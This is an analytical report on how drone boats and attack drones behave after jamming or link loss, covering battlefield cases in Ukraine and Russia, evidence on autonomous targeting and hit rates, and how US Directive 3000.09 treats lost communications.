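Nobody has said that this drone lost its link or stopped by design, so the case shows only what can happen to a disabled vehicle near an enemy. Even an old model may be useful to its captors. *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV* (Barrett, 2026) quotes Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy as saying that the drone could help Iran's Revolutionary Guards improve their own designs.

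A boat that loses its link in hostile waters could instead withdraw along a route its operators had prepared. It would need navigation that works under jamming and software that can avoid other vessels. If two dozen boats lost contact together, they would also need separate routes, or they might converge on the same point. A boat could stop inside a test range and withdraw elsewhere, but its operators would have to set the boundary correctly before the link failed.

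### Deployment in 2026

The Navy kept expanding its use of these boats, and in March 2026 the Pentagon confirmed that GARCs were patrolling as part of the US campaign against Iran. *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (Jeans, 2026) reports that they had logged over 450 hours and more than 2,200 nautical miles. A source briefed on the matter told Jeans that a GARC had recently become inoperable in another failed test in the Middle East. The military's spokesman declined to comment on setbacks in testing and called the GARC "an emerging capability".

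Other boats did well. Novelly (2026), in *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*, reported that in June a Saronic boat rescued the crew of a helicopter that had come down at sea. The defence acquisition newsletter *Headlines* reports that three Corsairs hit the port at Bandar Abbas Naval Base in Iran, in the first US combat strikes by drone boats. These successes show that the boats can be useful in war, but not how they behave when they lose their communications link. When Jeans reported on the Starlink outage in April 2026, no fix had been announced.

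The Pentagon is putting most drone programmes, including those for small boats, under one office, according to The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV*. This may help because a single buyer could require every company to use the same messages between a boat's onboard systems and its autonomy software, though it may not do so.

In October 2026 the Navy sent an uncrewed surface vessel to sea with an aircraft carrier and its escorts for the first time. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* asks what would happen to such vessels if the ship controlling them were lost. The controlling ship would be another single point of failure, even if every vessel had several independent links to it. A second ship could take over only if it already had the right equipment and authority, and its crew knew what each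 vessel was doing when the first ship stopped communicating.

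## Attack drones that guide themselves after jamming

A drone boat that loses contact can usually stop and wait, but an attack drone in Ukraine often completes the attack without its operator. Both armies jam the radio links between pilots and their drones. Jammers often protect the most valuable targets, so the link may fail just when the pilot most needs it. Designers on both sides have responded with terminal guidance, in which a weapon steers itself to a target in the last part of its flight.

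These drones are designed to hand control to software when jamming cuts the pilot's signal, but the decisions left to the software vary widely. Some drones only hold a course until the signal returns, while others can attack something that no person has seen. News reports tend to call both kinds "AI drones".

### How the pilot hands over

Kateryna Bondar describes a widely used Ukrainian guidance system in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The pilot flies the drone by hand while watching its video and the link quality. If jamming begins on the way to the target, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has left the jammed area. Once the drone is near the target, the pilot confirms the target on the video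 and locks on. The software then steers the drone to the chosen point, and the pilot can make small corrections if the link still works.

The pilot in this sequence hands over before the link fails, so the handover is much better prepared than the one at Kanoya. The pilot chooses the moment and knows that the software is steering and where the drone is going. If the picture freezes before the handover, the pilot may not know whether the drone is still cruising, has crashed or has reached the target.

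Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone passes control from the machine to a human. According to CSIS, it flies parts of its route by itself, but an operator mostly steers the final approach. One operator described a target over 1,250 kilometres away and said such attacks often go ahead without a video link. Ukrainian officials would not comment on how the operator stays in contact with the drone, so it is unclear how much the operator can see or change.

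### Four things the software may do

A drone that has lost contact may keep flying, keep tracking a target the operator chose, find a target again after losing sight of it, or choose a new target. Each of these leaves more of the decision to the software than the one before.

A drone that keeps flying may hold its course or follow a planned route. Jamming of satellite navigation makes a route harder to follow, so some drones compare the ground below with stored pictures. Ukraine's defence ministry, quoted by Euromaidan Press, describes drones that do this. Russia has adopted the method for its Geran attack drones, according to a Ukrainian defence adviser cited in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). Navigation alone doesn't let a drone recognise a target, but a drone sent to a fixed point can still kill, because it will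 fly there regardless of who is present.

When a drone loses contact with its operator, onboard software can keep it following an object the operator has already selected on the video image. This is the best-documented use of onboard software in that situation. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, wrote that both countries had been working on it since at least mid-2023. It added that these drones could home in on a target after losing their operator but could not yet tell targets apart on their own.

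Tracking is now common on both sides. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, reports that Ukraine began using it widely on small drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (24 Канал, August 2026) cites an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment who said more and more Ukrainian drones could finish a mission after jamming cut them off.

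The main Russian example is the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. Bondar's April 2026 CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, says that every mass-produced version has basic guidance of this kind. If the link fails after the operator has locked on, the drone continues the attack. Russian forces launched about 2,200 drones of one version in September 2025 alone, but nobody has published how many of them lost contact or how many hit anything.

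The Molniya's tracking software picks out an object by its contrast and movement, and does not classify it, for example as a tank or a bus. Only the operator can identify the object, and must do so before the link fails.

Recovering a lost target is harder than tracking one. Suppose a lorry drives behind some trees and a lorry comes out on the other side a few seconds later. While the first lorry was in view, the software could identify it by tracking it continuously, but now it must determine from appearance whether the second is the same vehicle. The operator never made that decision, and if the software accepts a rough likeness, it has in effect selected a new target. The US directive on autonomy in weapons distinguishes new targets from those an operator selected before communications failed, and a mistaken recovery would make that distinction less clear.

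There is little public evidence that drones in Ukraine find a target again after losing it. Helsing, a German company, advertises that its HX-2 attack drone can re-identify a target without a continuous data connection, but that doesn't show the drone has done so in combat. Videos of successful strikes rarely show whether the software lost the target and found it again.

Videos can also mislead about who was steering. The maker of Russia's Lancet attack drone credited it with hitting fast-moving Ukrainian boats, apparently using advanced onboard guidance. Ukrainian specialists who spoke to CSIS reviewed footage of one such attack and thought the drone's movements better fitted a human pilot. However, a Lancet operator described an AI feature he could switch on for the final approach, which "takes over and does the job". The feature may well exist but not have been used in that attack.

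### Drones that choose their own targets

A drone chooses a new target if it selects an object that no operator picked, usually from categories that people loaded before launch. As of late 2026, both countries have probably used such drones in combat, though the evidence for each differs.

Russia's V2U drone is the longest-running case. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known combat use to February 2025, in the Sumy region. The article relies on Ukrainian military intelligence and adds the caveat "if these reports are true". CSIS later concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Drones recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of contacting an operator, and Ukrainian specialists found onboard software for recognising vehicles, infrastructure and people.

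A missing modem shows that nobody could steer the drone, but it may have been flying to a fixed point, as cruise missiles have long done without an operator. Recognition software shows that the drone was able to select targets, but neither finding shows that it did so on a particular flight.

CSIS relies on observed behaviour as evidence that V2U drones choose targets independently. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. But V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 still contained modems, so an operator could perhaps have redirected the drones in May, which weakens the attack as evidence of independent choice. The case is stronger for later V2Us that no operator could have redirected.

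On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent the drone to the station, where it selected a target by itself. Its developers had apparently trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching the tanks. Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians.

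As evidence for that account, Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that investigators found cameras and small commercial computers in the drones that struck the city, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so specialists could examine its pictures of the terrain and code that, they said, listed the kinds of object the drone would attack.

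This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most claims about autonomous weapons because it includes hardware, software and radio silence. Nvidia confirmed that reporters' photographs showed one of its computers. But the photographs were of wreckage from two other drones, not the one that killed the three people, and the technical analysis came from Ukrainian officials, experts and investigators. It seems well established that the drone could choose a target, but the claim that it had chosen a propane tank when it hit the building is an inference, though a reasonable one.

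Russia seems to have used such drones over the city before this attack. Three days earlier, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, had reported large numbers of them there. According to Meduza, Ukraine says that Russia had been testing them in the city since May.

Ukraine has also tested drones that select targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that a drone with no radio connection to a pilot had carried out test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea, but that nobody was mass-producing it. Toggweiler, in *Russische Soldaten von autonomen KI-Drohnen getötet*, reported in 2026 that in a test two years earlier, a Ukrainian unit had used autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers and destroy a lorry. If so, Bondar overlooked at least one trial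 when stating in March 2025 that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield".

Other Ukrainian drones have a similar ability, but there is no clear evidence of whether or how often soldiers use it. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), the Bumblebee, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company, Swift Beat, can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming.

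| After losing contact, the drone | Ukraine | Russia | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps flying | In wide use | In wide use | Official statements, interviews, wreckage |
| Keeps tracking the operator's target | In wide use | In wide use | Pilots, manufacturers, technical analysis |
| Recovers a target it lost from view | Advertised, but use is unclear | Unclear | Manufacturers' claims |
| Chooses a new target | Combat tests | Probably in repeated use | Ukrainian officials' accounts, and wreckage of Russian drones |

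The handover also happens earlier in drones without antennas. In a Molniya with a link, control passes from the pilot to the software near the target, but in one without a link it passes at launch. The designers left out the operator's link so that there would be nothing to jam.

### What happened in Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian airfields with small drones it had smuggled into Russia. The SBU says that its best drone operators gathered at a control point and that the drones destroyed 41 aircraft, a third of Russia's strategic fleet.

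In a statement quoted by Janes, a defence publisher, the SBU said that some of the drones lost signal and switched to artificial intelligence "along a preplanned route". It said each warhead then went off when the drone touched a "specifically designated target".

An SBU source gave Kyiv Post a seemingly different account, in which operators controlled the drones in real time from thousands of kilometres away. Both accounts could be true if people flew the drones whenever the link worked and the software took over when it failed. Vasyl Maliuk, the head of the SBU, mentioned both remote operation and artificial intelligence. RBC-Ukraine reports that the operators received specific targets beforehand. Janes noted that a picture of the operators' screen showed software that could fly the drones to set points, but thought that people had probably steered the last part of the flight by hand.

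If the SBU's statement is accurate, drones kept flying towards targets that people had designated. Nothing in the statement suggests that a drone chose a new target. The drones may also have used cameras to adjust the final approach, but a drone could in principle hit a large parked aircraft just by following a route. The statement does not include how many drones lost signal or how many of those hit an aircraft.

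The SBU had good reasons to present the operation as technically impressive, and outsiders cannot check its statement without the flight records. Spiderweb is still a useful example of a handover in favourable conditions. The targets were large and stationary, people had studied them in advance, and civilians were less likely to walk up to a bomber than to a lorry on a public road.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

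Many accounts date the first use of an autonomous weapon against people to Libya, several years before these attacks. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting there between the government and forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reproduces the panel's description of attacks on supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel attributed those attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and to other similar weapons.

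The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. The panel wrote that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. That statement describes how the weapons were set up and does not establish that a Kargu-2 selected a person and attacked. The panel's use of "or" also leaves it unclear which weapon hit the convoys. The panel also wrote that the weapons had "remotely engaged" the soldiers, which could mean that an operator was involved.

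A National Public Radio report carried by KPBS (2021) noted that people can also operate the Kargu-2 manually. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, therefore refers to a "possible use" and notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

The Libyan case is therefore good evidence that a weapon with this capability was probably present on a battlefield, but it does little to show that the weapon chose its own targets there. The Zaporizhzhia case is much better documented because investigators recovered similar drones and could examine their software.

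### How often the drones hit

Drones with onboard guidance probably hit more often than those a pilot steers all the way, but nobody has published reliable figures. The most widely repeated estimate, from CSIS, is that about 10 to 20 per cent of attacks succeed without the guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with these numbers, but the report gives no count of flights.

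A Ukrainian official gave Reuters a similar figure in 2024, in a story carried by the Christian Science Monitor. The official said that most units hit their targets with 30 to 50 per cent of their drones and that new pilots might manage only 10 per cent, and predicted a rate of about 80 per cent for drones with AI. Developers claimed that rate in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025), but the commander of a National Guard drone unit reported mixed results from his own tests.

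| Who gave the figures | Flown by hand | With onboard guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50%, or as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | One official's statement; the second figure was a prediction |
| Interviewees from the military and companies, 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews, with no published record of flights |
| Front-line operators, 2025 | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | None given | Interviews |
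| Developers, 2025 | None given | About 80% | Manufacturers' claims, which a commander partly disputed |

How much onboard guidance improves the hit rate depends on the pilot's skill. A rise from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent is an increase of 3.5 to 8 times, though CSIS summarises it as three to four times. A highly skilled pilot who already hits 30 to 50 per cent of the time would improve by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Onboard guidance seems to help beginners most, which fits the finding that soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less.

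The percentage also depends on which drones are counted. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and jamming stops 50 before the pilots can lock on. If 40 of the remaining 50 hit, a manufacturer can truthfully report 80 per cent, although only 40 per cent of the drones launched hit their targets. It is unclear which rate the interviewees were giving. They also define a hit differently from how a pilot might. CSIS explains that Ukrainian forces expected the guided drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at a tank's weakest point.

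Pilots may also use the guidance when it is most likely to work, for example against a large vehicle in daylight. A fair comparison would assign guided and unguided drones at random to similar missions, but an army at war is unlikely to do this. Much of the published evidence also relies on one analyst, Bondar. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit, but it cited Bondar, so it is not independent support.

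None of these figures measures how often drones strike the wrong target, so a drone that locks on to a civilian lorry and strikes it counts as a hit.

According to Breaking Defense, Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, roughly 0.5 per cent of its total drone purchases. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, but this estimate does not show how many it received.

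### What the operator can no longer do

A pilot with a working link can watch the target until the last moment. Once jamming cuts the link in both directions, the pilot cannot see a civilian arrive, correct a mistaken lock or cancel the attack. If only the uplink fails, the pilot can still watch but cannot intervene.

Drones spend longer without human control as the technology improves. CSIS reports that the distance at which drones can recognise a target in combat rose from about 300 metres to an average of one kilometre. At 25 metres a second, a drone covers 300 metres in 12 seconds and a kilometre in 40. Locking on from farther away helps the drone start its attack outside the jammer's reach, but it also leaves more time for the scene to change. In 40 seconds, a person can walk more than 50 metres and a car can drive most of the way through a village.

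Tracking software that follows a shape by its contrast and movement cannot detect that a child has come near the target. More capable software could in principle recognise people and break off the attack, but someone would have to program it to do so, set how confident the identification must be, and accept that it would sometimes break off unnecessarily.

A drone may lock onto the wrong target because the pilot mistook an ambulance for an army lorry in a poor picture, or because the tracking software slipped from one vehicle to another beside it. With a link, the pilot has a few more seconds and a closer view in which to notice the mistake. Reuters interviewed a Ukrainian pilot, Mex, about a 20-kilometre strike on what "appeared to be" a Russian tank, which he said would have been impossible without onboard guidance (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). A pilot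 would naturally check such an identification close to the target, but that is where jamming most often cuts off the view.

Even with a working link, a pilot may be unable to cancel an attack in time. CSIS mentions delays of two to three seconds, during which a drone flying at 25 metres a second travels 50 to 75 metres. If someone steps out when the drone is 40 metres away, it will reach them before the pilot can stop it.

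CSIS says that human operators in Ukraine can override the software. It also says that a drone can lock on from outside the jammed area and proceed "without a human in the loop". These descriptions apply to different parts of the flight. Operators can override the software only while the link works, so an enemy who jams the link also removes the override. The United Nations proposals on human control of weapons address whether the pilot's earlier approval is still enough once the link is lost.

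The drone in Zaporizhzhia had no link to a pilot as it approached the building, so nobody could correct it or use the last chance to reconsider the attack. But the software alone was not to blame for the deaths. People had already decided to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and a pilot with a perfect link who carried out that order might have killed as many civilians or more.

### The argument from military necessity

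Soldiers and manufacturers argue that jamming leaves them no choice but to use onboard guidance. According to the Forbes report summarised by Euromaidan Press, at least half of small attack drones fail to reach their targets because of jamming. If so, an army without onboard guidance has to launch many more drones for each hit. CSIS was told that one or two guided drones could do the work of eight or nine unguided ones. Each extra launch costs money and may expose a crew to attack.

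Ukraine adds that it has fewer soldiers than Russia. Fedorov told the New York Times that robots and drones should do the fighting wherever possible (NV, *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*). On this view, refusing to hand control to a machine also harms the soldiers who have to go forward instead.

The argument is convincing for a drone that keeps tracking a target its pilot has just confirmed, because the interval is short and the alternative is often a drone that falls at random. It is much less convincing for a drone that chooses a new target. When the jamming is near the target, a pilot can still choose the target before the drone gets close and let the software finish the attack. To justify letting the software choose, an army would have to show that jamming is so extensive that no person can ever see the target in time, and that the software distinguishes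 well enough between soldiers and civilians. Published hit rates do not measure how well it makes that distinction.

Some of the benefits of onboard guidance have little to do with jamming. Hills block radio signals, inexperienced pilots miss, and video delay makes moving vehicles hard to hit. An army could also address these problems with relay aircraft or more training. Some of the jamming comes from Ukraine's own forces. According to CSIS, Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, said Ukrainian jammers frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones. Better coordination could reduce this interference without leaving more decisions to the drones.

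Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, opposes drones that select their own targets, whatever the military gain. In *Ukranian Drones*, he calls the capacity to select targets autonomously "a moral line that should not be crossed". His objection does not depend on error rates, so better software would not answer it. Someone who thinks military necessity justifies these drones may reply that a soldier killed for lack of one has as strong a moral claim as anyone. The two sides disagree about whether letting a machine choose whom to kill is wrong in itself or only a risk to weigh against others.

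There is also a military case against full autonomy. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, Valle (June 2026) wrote that pilots in Ukraine still flew drones by hand to the target area, and that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. Commanders have reason to keep the choice of target, because a drone that chooses for itself may waste its warhead on a decoy or a wreck, or attack their own troops.

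The headline of LB.ua's interview with Maksym Savanevskyi quotes the view that it is already impossible to stop the development of autonomous drones. Savanevskyi may be right that development will continue, but he is communications director of The Fourth Law, which sells guidance modules for these drones and so has a commercial interest in that view. Even if he is right, armies can still decide which functions to switch on and where.

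### Avoiding the handover with a cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable, so a radio jammer cannot interrupt them, and the pilot can see the target and call off the attack until the moment of impact. Both armies use such drones, so jamming does not always force them to choose between losing a drone and handing control to software.

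CSIS notes that the cable adds weight, reduces the explosive a drone can carry and shortens its flight. The report presents the Molniya's onboard guidance as a way to get similar protection from jamming without those drawbacks. Cables are also useless for targets hundreds of kilometres away. At shorter ranges they can snag or break, and designers must still decide what the drone should do alone if that happens.

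At short range, where most small attack drones operate, fibre-optic control therefore weakens the argument that onboard guidance is necessary. The argument remains largely intact at long range. An army that can reach a target with a cable-controlled drone has to justify onboard guidance by its lower weight or greater convenience, which is a weaker argument than having no alternative, though how much weaker depends on the mission. If a cable-controlled drone cannot carry enough explosive to stop a tank, keeping the pilot in control does little to help the soldiers facing that tank.

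A pilot using a cable may also still misidentify a vehicle or intend to attack civilians. But the cable preserves the pilot's chance to notice a mistake and act on it, and makes it easier to say afterwards who was responsible for the final approach.

### Breaking off when the link is lost

Designers could also make the drone abandon its attack when it loses contact, and turn back or come down without exploding. According to published descriptions, the Molniya and Ukraine's guidance systems instead continue the attack by default, because the guidance is meant to finish it after jamming.

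The military objection to making every drone break off when jammed is that a jammer would become a nearly perfect defence. As an invented example, suppose that 50 drones lose contact after locking on, and that three-quarters of them would hit if they continued. A rule to break off would give up about 37 hits. If something had gone wrong in two of the 50 attacks, such as a mistaken lock or a civilian arriving, the rule would also prevent up to two wrongful strikes. Even with real numbers, someone would have to decide how many missed tanks to accept to avoid killing civilians.

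After jamming, a drone could reasonably continue its attack in some areas and break off in others, provided it can still determine its location. Along much of the front, drones attack anything that moves and most civilians have probably left. In a city, a civilian is far more likely to arrive in the 40 seconds after a lock.

Another option is for the pilot's approval to expire after a set number of seconds, so that the drone finishes an attack it has nearly completed but abandons one that has barely begun. The right limit would depend on how quickly the scene might change, so it could safely be longer for an attack on a parked bomber than for one on a lorry in traffic.

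Aborting an attack wastes less if the drone can return. A one-way drone that aborts is usually lost, along with the money and effort spent on it. CSIS reports that The Fourth Law was developing a drone whose software drops a bomb and then returns control to the pilot, who flies it back. The same design could return control after an aborted attack. The pilot would regain the link with the bomb still on board and could look at the target again, but would need to know, before touching the controls, whether the software was still locked on to it.

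## The US directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, helps determine what an American attack drone's software may do if jamming cuts it off from its operator. The 2012 version contained a sentence written for this situation, which the department removed in 2023. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered another revision.

The directive binds the department's offices and commanders. It is not a law, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy, but the policy does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones.

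### Who selected the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of the directive, classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an attack but does not have to approve it first.

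The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person decides what it attacks, however much of the flying the software does. The weapon may track and identify possible targets, time its shot and steer itself to impact. The person can also decide after launch, as Ukrainian pilots do when they lock on to a target with the drone already in flight.

The 2023 version defines "specific target group" for the first time. The term covers a particular formation of tanks but not all tanks of a given model. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, called this the most significant clarification in the new text. Under this definition, the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would count as autonomous if it was searching for any propane tank it could find.

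Some semi-autonomous weapons find their target only after launch. For example, a crew might fire a missile towards a ship they have selected, and the missile's seeker would switch on near the ship's expected position. The directive allows this if the crew's procedures maximise the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected target.

The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. A fibre-optic attack drone might fall under the last exclusion, because its pilot steers it through a cable until impact. But if onboard software took over when the cable snapped, it would be hard to argue that the operator was guiding the drone by hand.

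### Interfaces, tests and limits

Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch objected that neither version explains what level is appropriate or who decides. The directive's more specific requirements are easier to apply to a weapon with a poor communications link.

The directive requires an operator's display to be easy for trained people to understand, report the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 version adds that the display should clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. The rule concerns decisions about targets, so it would not necessarily have covered the throttle at Kanoya, but it would help an operator who regains the link mid-attack and does not know whether the software is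 still locked on.

The directive requires testing to be realistic and to account for enemies who adapt. It lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. After a software change, testers must look for new operating states. They may have to retest the whole weapon if the change affects its state transition matrix, which describes how the system can move from one state to another. The diagrams of the Reaper's switching rule show such transitions on a small scale. A software update that gave a drone a new response to jamming would add a state or a transition, so it should lead to new tests.

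The 2012 directive required these measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, whereas the 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence", which Scharre described as a softer requirement. The newer wording is probably more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy, but it gives officials more discretion to decide they have tested enough.

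A weapon must also complete its attack within a time that matches the intentions of its commander and operator. The 2023 version adds a geographic area and other limits. If the weapon cannot stay within these limits, it must end the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. A weapon that has lost its link cannot obtain input, so it must end the engagement. This is the closest the current public text comes to a rule for lost communications.

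Scharre concluded that the department must limit the time and area in which any autonomous weapon it fields can operate. However, the directive sets no maximum for either. A drone allowed to search one road for ten minutes and a drone allowed to search a whole province for a day could both comply, if their commanders intended those limits. The area limit also depends on navigation, and a drone with a spoofed position could leave its area without detecting that it had.

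The directive does not require that an operator be able to call off every attack. A fire-and-forget missile, which needs no guidance from its crew after launch, can count as semi-autonomous. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 version incorporates, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways, but they do not specify whether this ability must remain when the link is lost. A weapon could meet their wording by shutting itself down when it detected a fault, but it could not detect that its operator had chosen the wrong vehicle.

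### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must review and approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces start using them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some autonomous weapons with limited uses, such as a supervised system that shoots down missiles aimed at a base. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

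Under the 2012 version of the directive, three officials had to request a waiver together, and the waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. In the 2023 version, any one of the officials can request a waiver, and the waiver clause no longer makes an exception for legal reviews. Another part of the directive still requires the armed services to carry out those reviews.

A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch. In January 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strictly reviewers would treat a drone that selects targets while its communications are jammed. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

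### The sentence on lost communications

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required certain weapons to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not autonomously select and engage targets that had "not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". The rule covered only semi-autonomous weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms".

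| Weapon | Did the 2012 sentence cover it? |
|---|---|
| Missile on an uncrewed aircraft, with each target selected by an operator | Yes |
| One-way attack drone with a built-in warhead, steered to a target its operator selected | Probably, unless officials classed the drone as a munition and not as an uncrewed platform |
| The same missile on a crewed aircraft | No |
| Autonomous weapon, with or without a supervisor | No |
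| Unarmed surveillance drone | No, because the whole directive excludes it |

The sentence did not require a weapon to break off its attack if it lost its link. A drone could still strike the target its operator had selected, even if a civilian had since arrived. The sentence applied to degraded links as well as lost ones, so a designer could not let software choose a new target just because the video had become too poor for the operator to choose one.

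The sentence used the word "must", but it appeared in a list of uses that did not need senior review, so it worked more like a condition for that exemption than a ban. Developers of a drone that would choose new targets after losing its link could not use the exemption, but they could apparently still ask the senior officials to approve the drone.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) kept the sentence when it was amended in May 2017, with changes the department described as administrative. The 2023 version has no equivalent. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is intended to function autonomously.

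A drone designed to switch to choosing its own targets when jammed therefore needs senior review under either version, because it has an autonomous mode. The 2023 rule also applies to weapons on crewed aircraft and ships. But designers of semi-autonomous weapons no longer have an explicit instruction about what must happen when communications fail, so they have to work it out from the definitions and the general rules on failure.

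The department may have considered the old sentence redundant, since a semi-autonomous weapon is by definition meant to attack only what an operator has selected. Garamone's news report for the department, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, described the core of the policy as unchanged. Neither Scharre's annotations nor Human Rights Watch's review discusses the missing sentence. Even if it was redundant, it was useful because it gave engineers and testers a specific transition to check, one that an enemy can trigger at will.

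Human Rights Watch criticised the removal of several references to "control". The 2012 text required weapons to be robust against failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the 2023 text drops that phrase. An official explained that people had asked what "control" meant and how it differed from "judgment". The criticism is only partly fair, because other passages in the 2023 text still require protection against interference by unauthorised parties. But an operator can exercise judgement by carefully approving a target and then lose control of the weapon when its link is jammed.

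### Defensive weapons with nobody nearby

Another change in 2023 may matter more than the deleted sentence when a link fails. The 2012 version exempted a supervised autonomous weapon from senior review if it defended a crewed base or the crewed ship or vehicle that carried it. Scharre explained that people at the same location could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand, without needing a radio.

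The 2023 version extends the exemption to networked weapons that protect a base or crewed ship from another location, and to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Suppose an uncrewed boat carries a gun that automatically fires at approaching drones. If its satellite link failed, as the link to two dozen Navy boats did in August 2025, there would be nobody on board to stop the gun. The exemption covers only attacks on equipment, not people, but the software could mistake an approaching crewed boat for a drone.

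The definition of a supervised weapon gives some protection because it requires that an operator be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the directive counts jamming as a cause of failure. On a strict reading, a gun that nobody can stop during jamming is not operator-supervised and needs senior review. An official could instead argue that supervision over a normally reliable link is enough. The text leaves unclear which reading is right, and the difference matters a lot for an uncrewed boat far out at sea.

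### Three drones after jamming

The directive does not bind Ukraine or Russia, but the drones they use are a good test of how it would apply to similar American weapons. For the drone in the table that searches an area, a commander approved the search before launch.

| After jamming, the drone | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the target its operator chose | No senior review | No senior review |
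| Recovers that target after losing sight of it | No senior review if it is designed to attack only the same target | No senior review if it is intended to attack only the same target |
| Searches an approved area for a type of target | Senior review, with a time limit | Senior review, with limits of time and area |

The tracking drone is the easiest case to classify, because both versions of the directive list terminal guidance to a selected target as a semi-autonomous function. Neither requires a working link during the final approach. If the software switches from the chosen lorry to a bus beside it, the failure has caused what the directive calls an unintended engagement. Designers must make such failures less likely and less harmful, but the possibility of one does not make the weapon autonomous.

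The directive has no specific rule for a drone that tries to find a target it has lost. If the drone accepts any lorry in place of the one its operator chose, it is attacking a type of target, which the 2023 definition does not count as a specific target group. But if its designers meant it to find only the chosen lorry, the word "intended" in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon would probably keep the drone in that category, even if it picked the wrong lorry fairly often.

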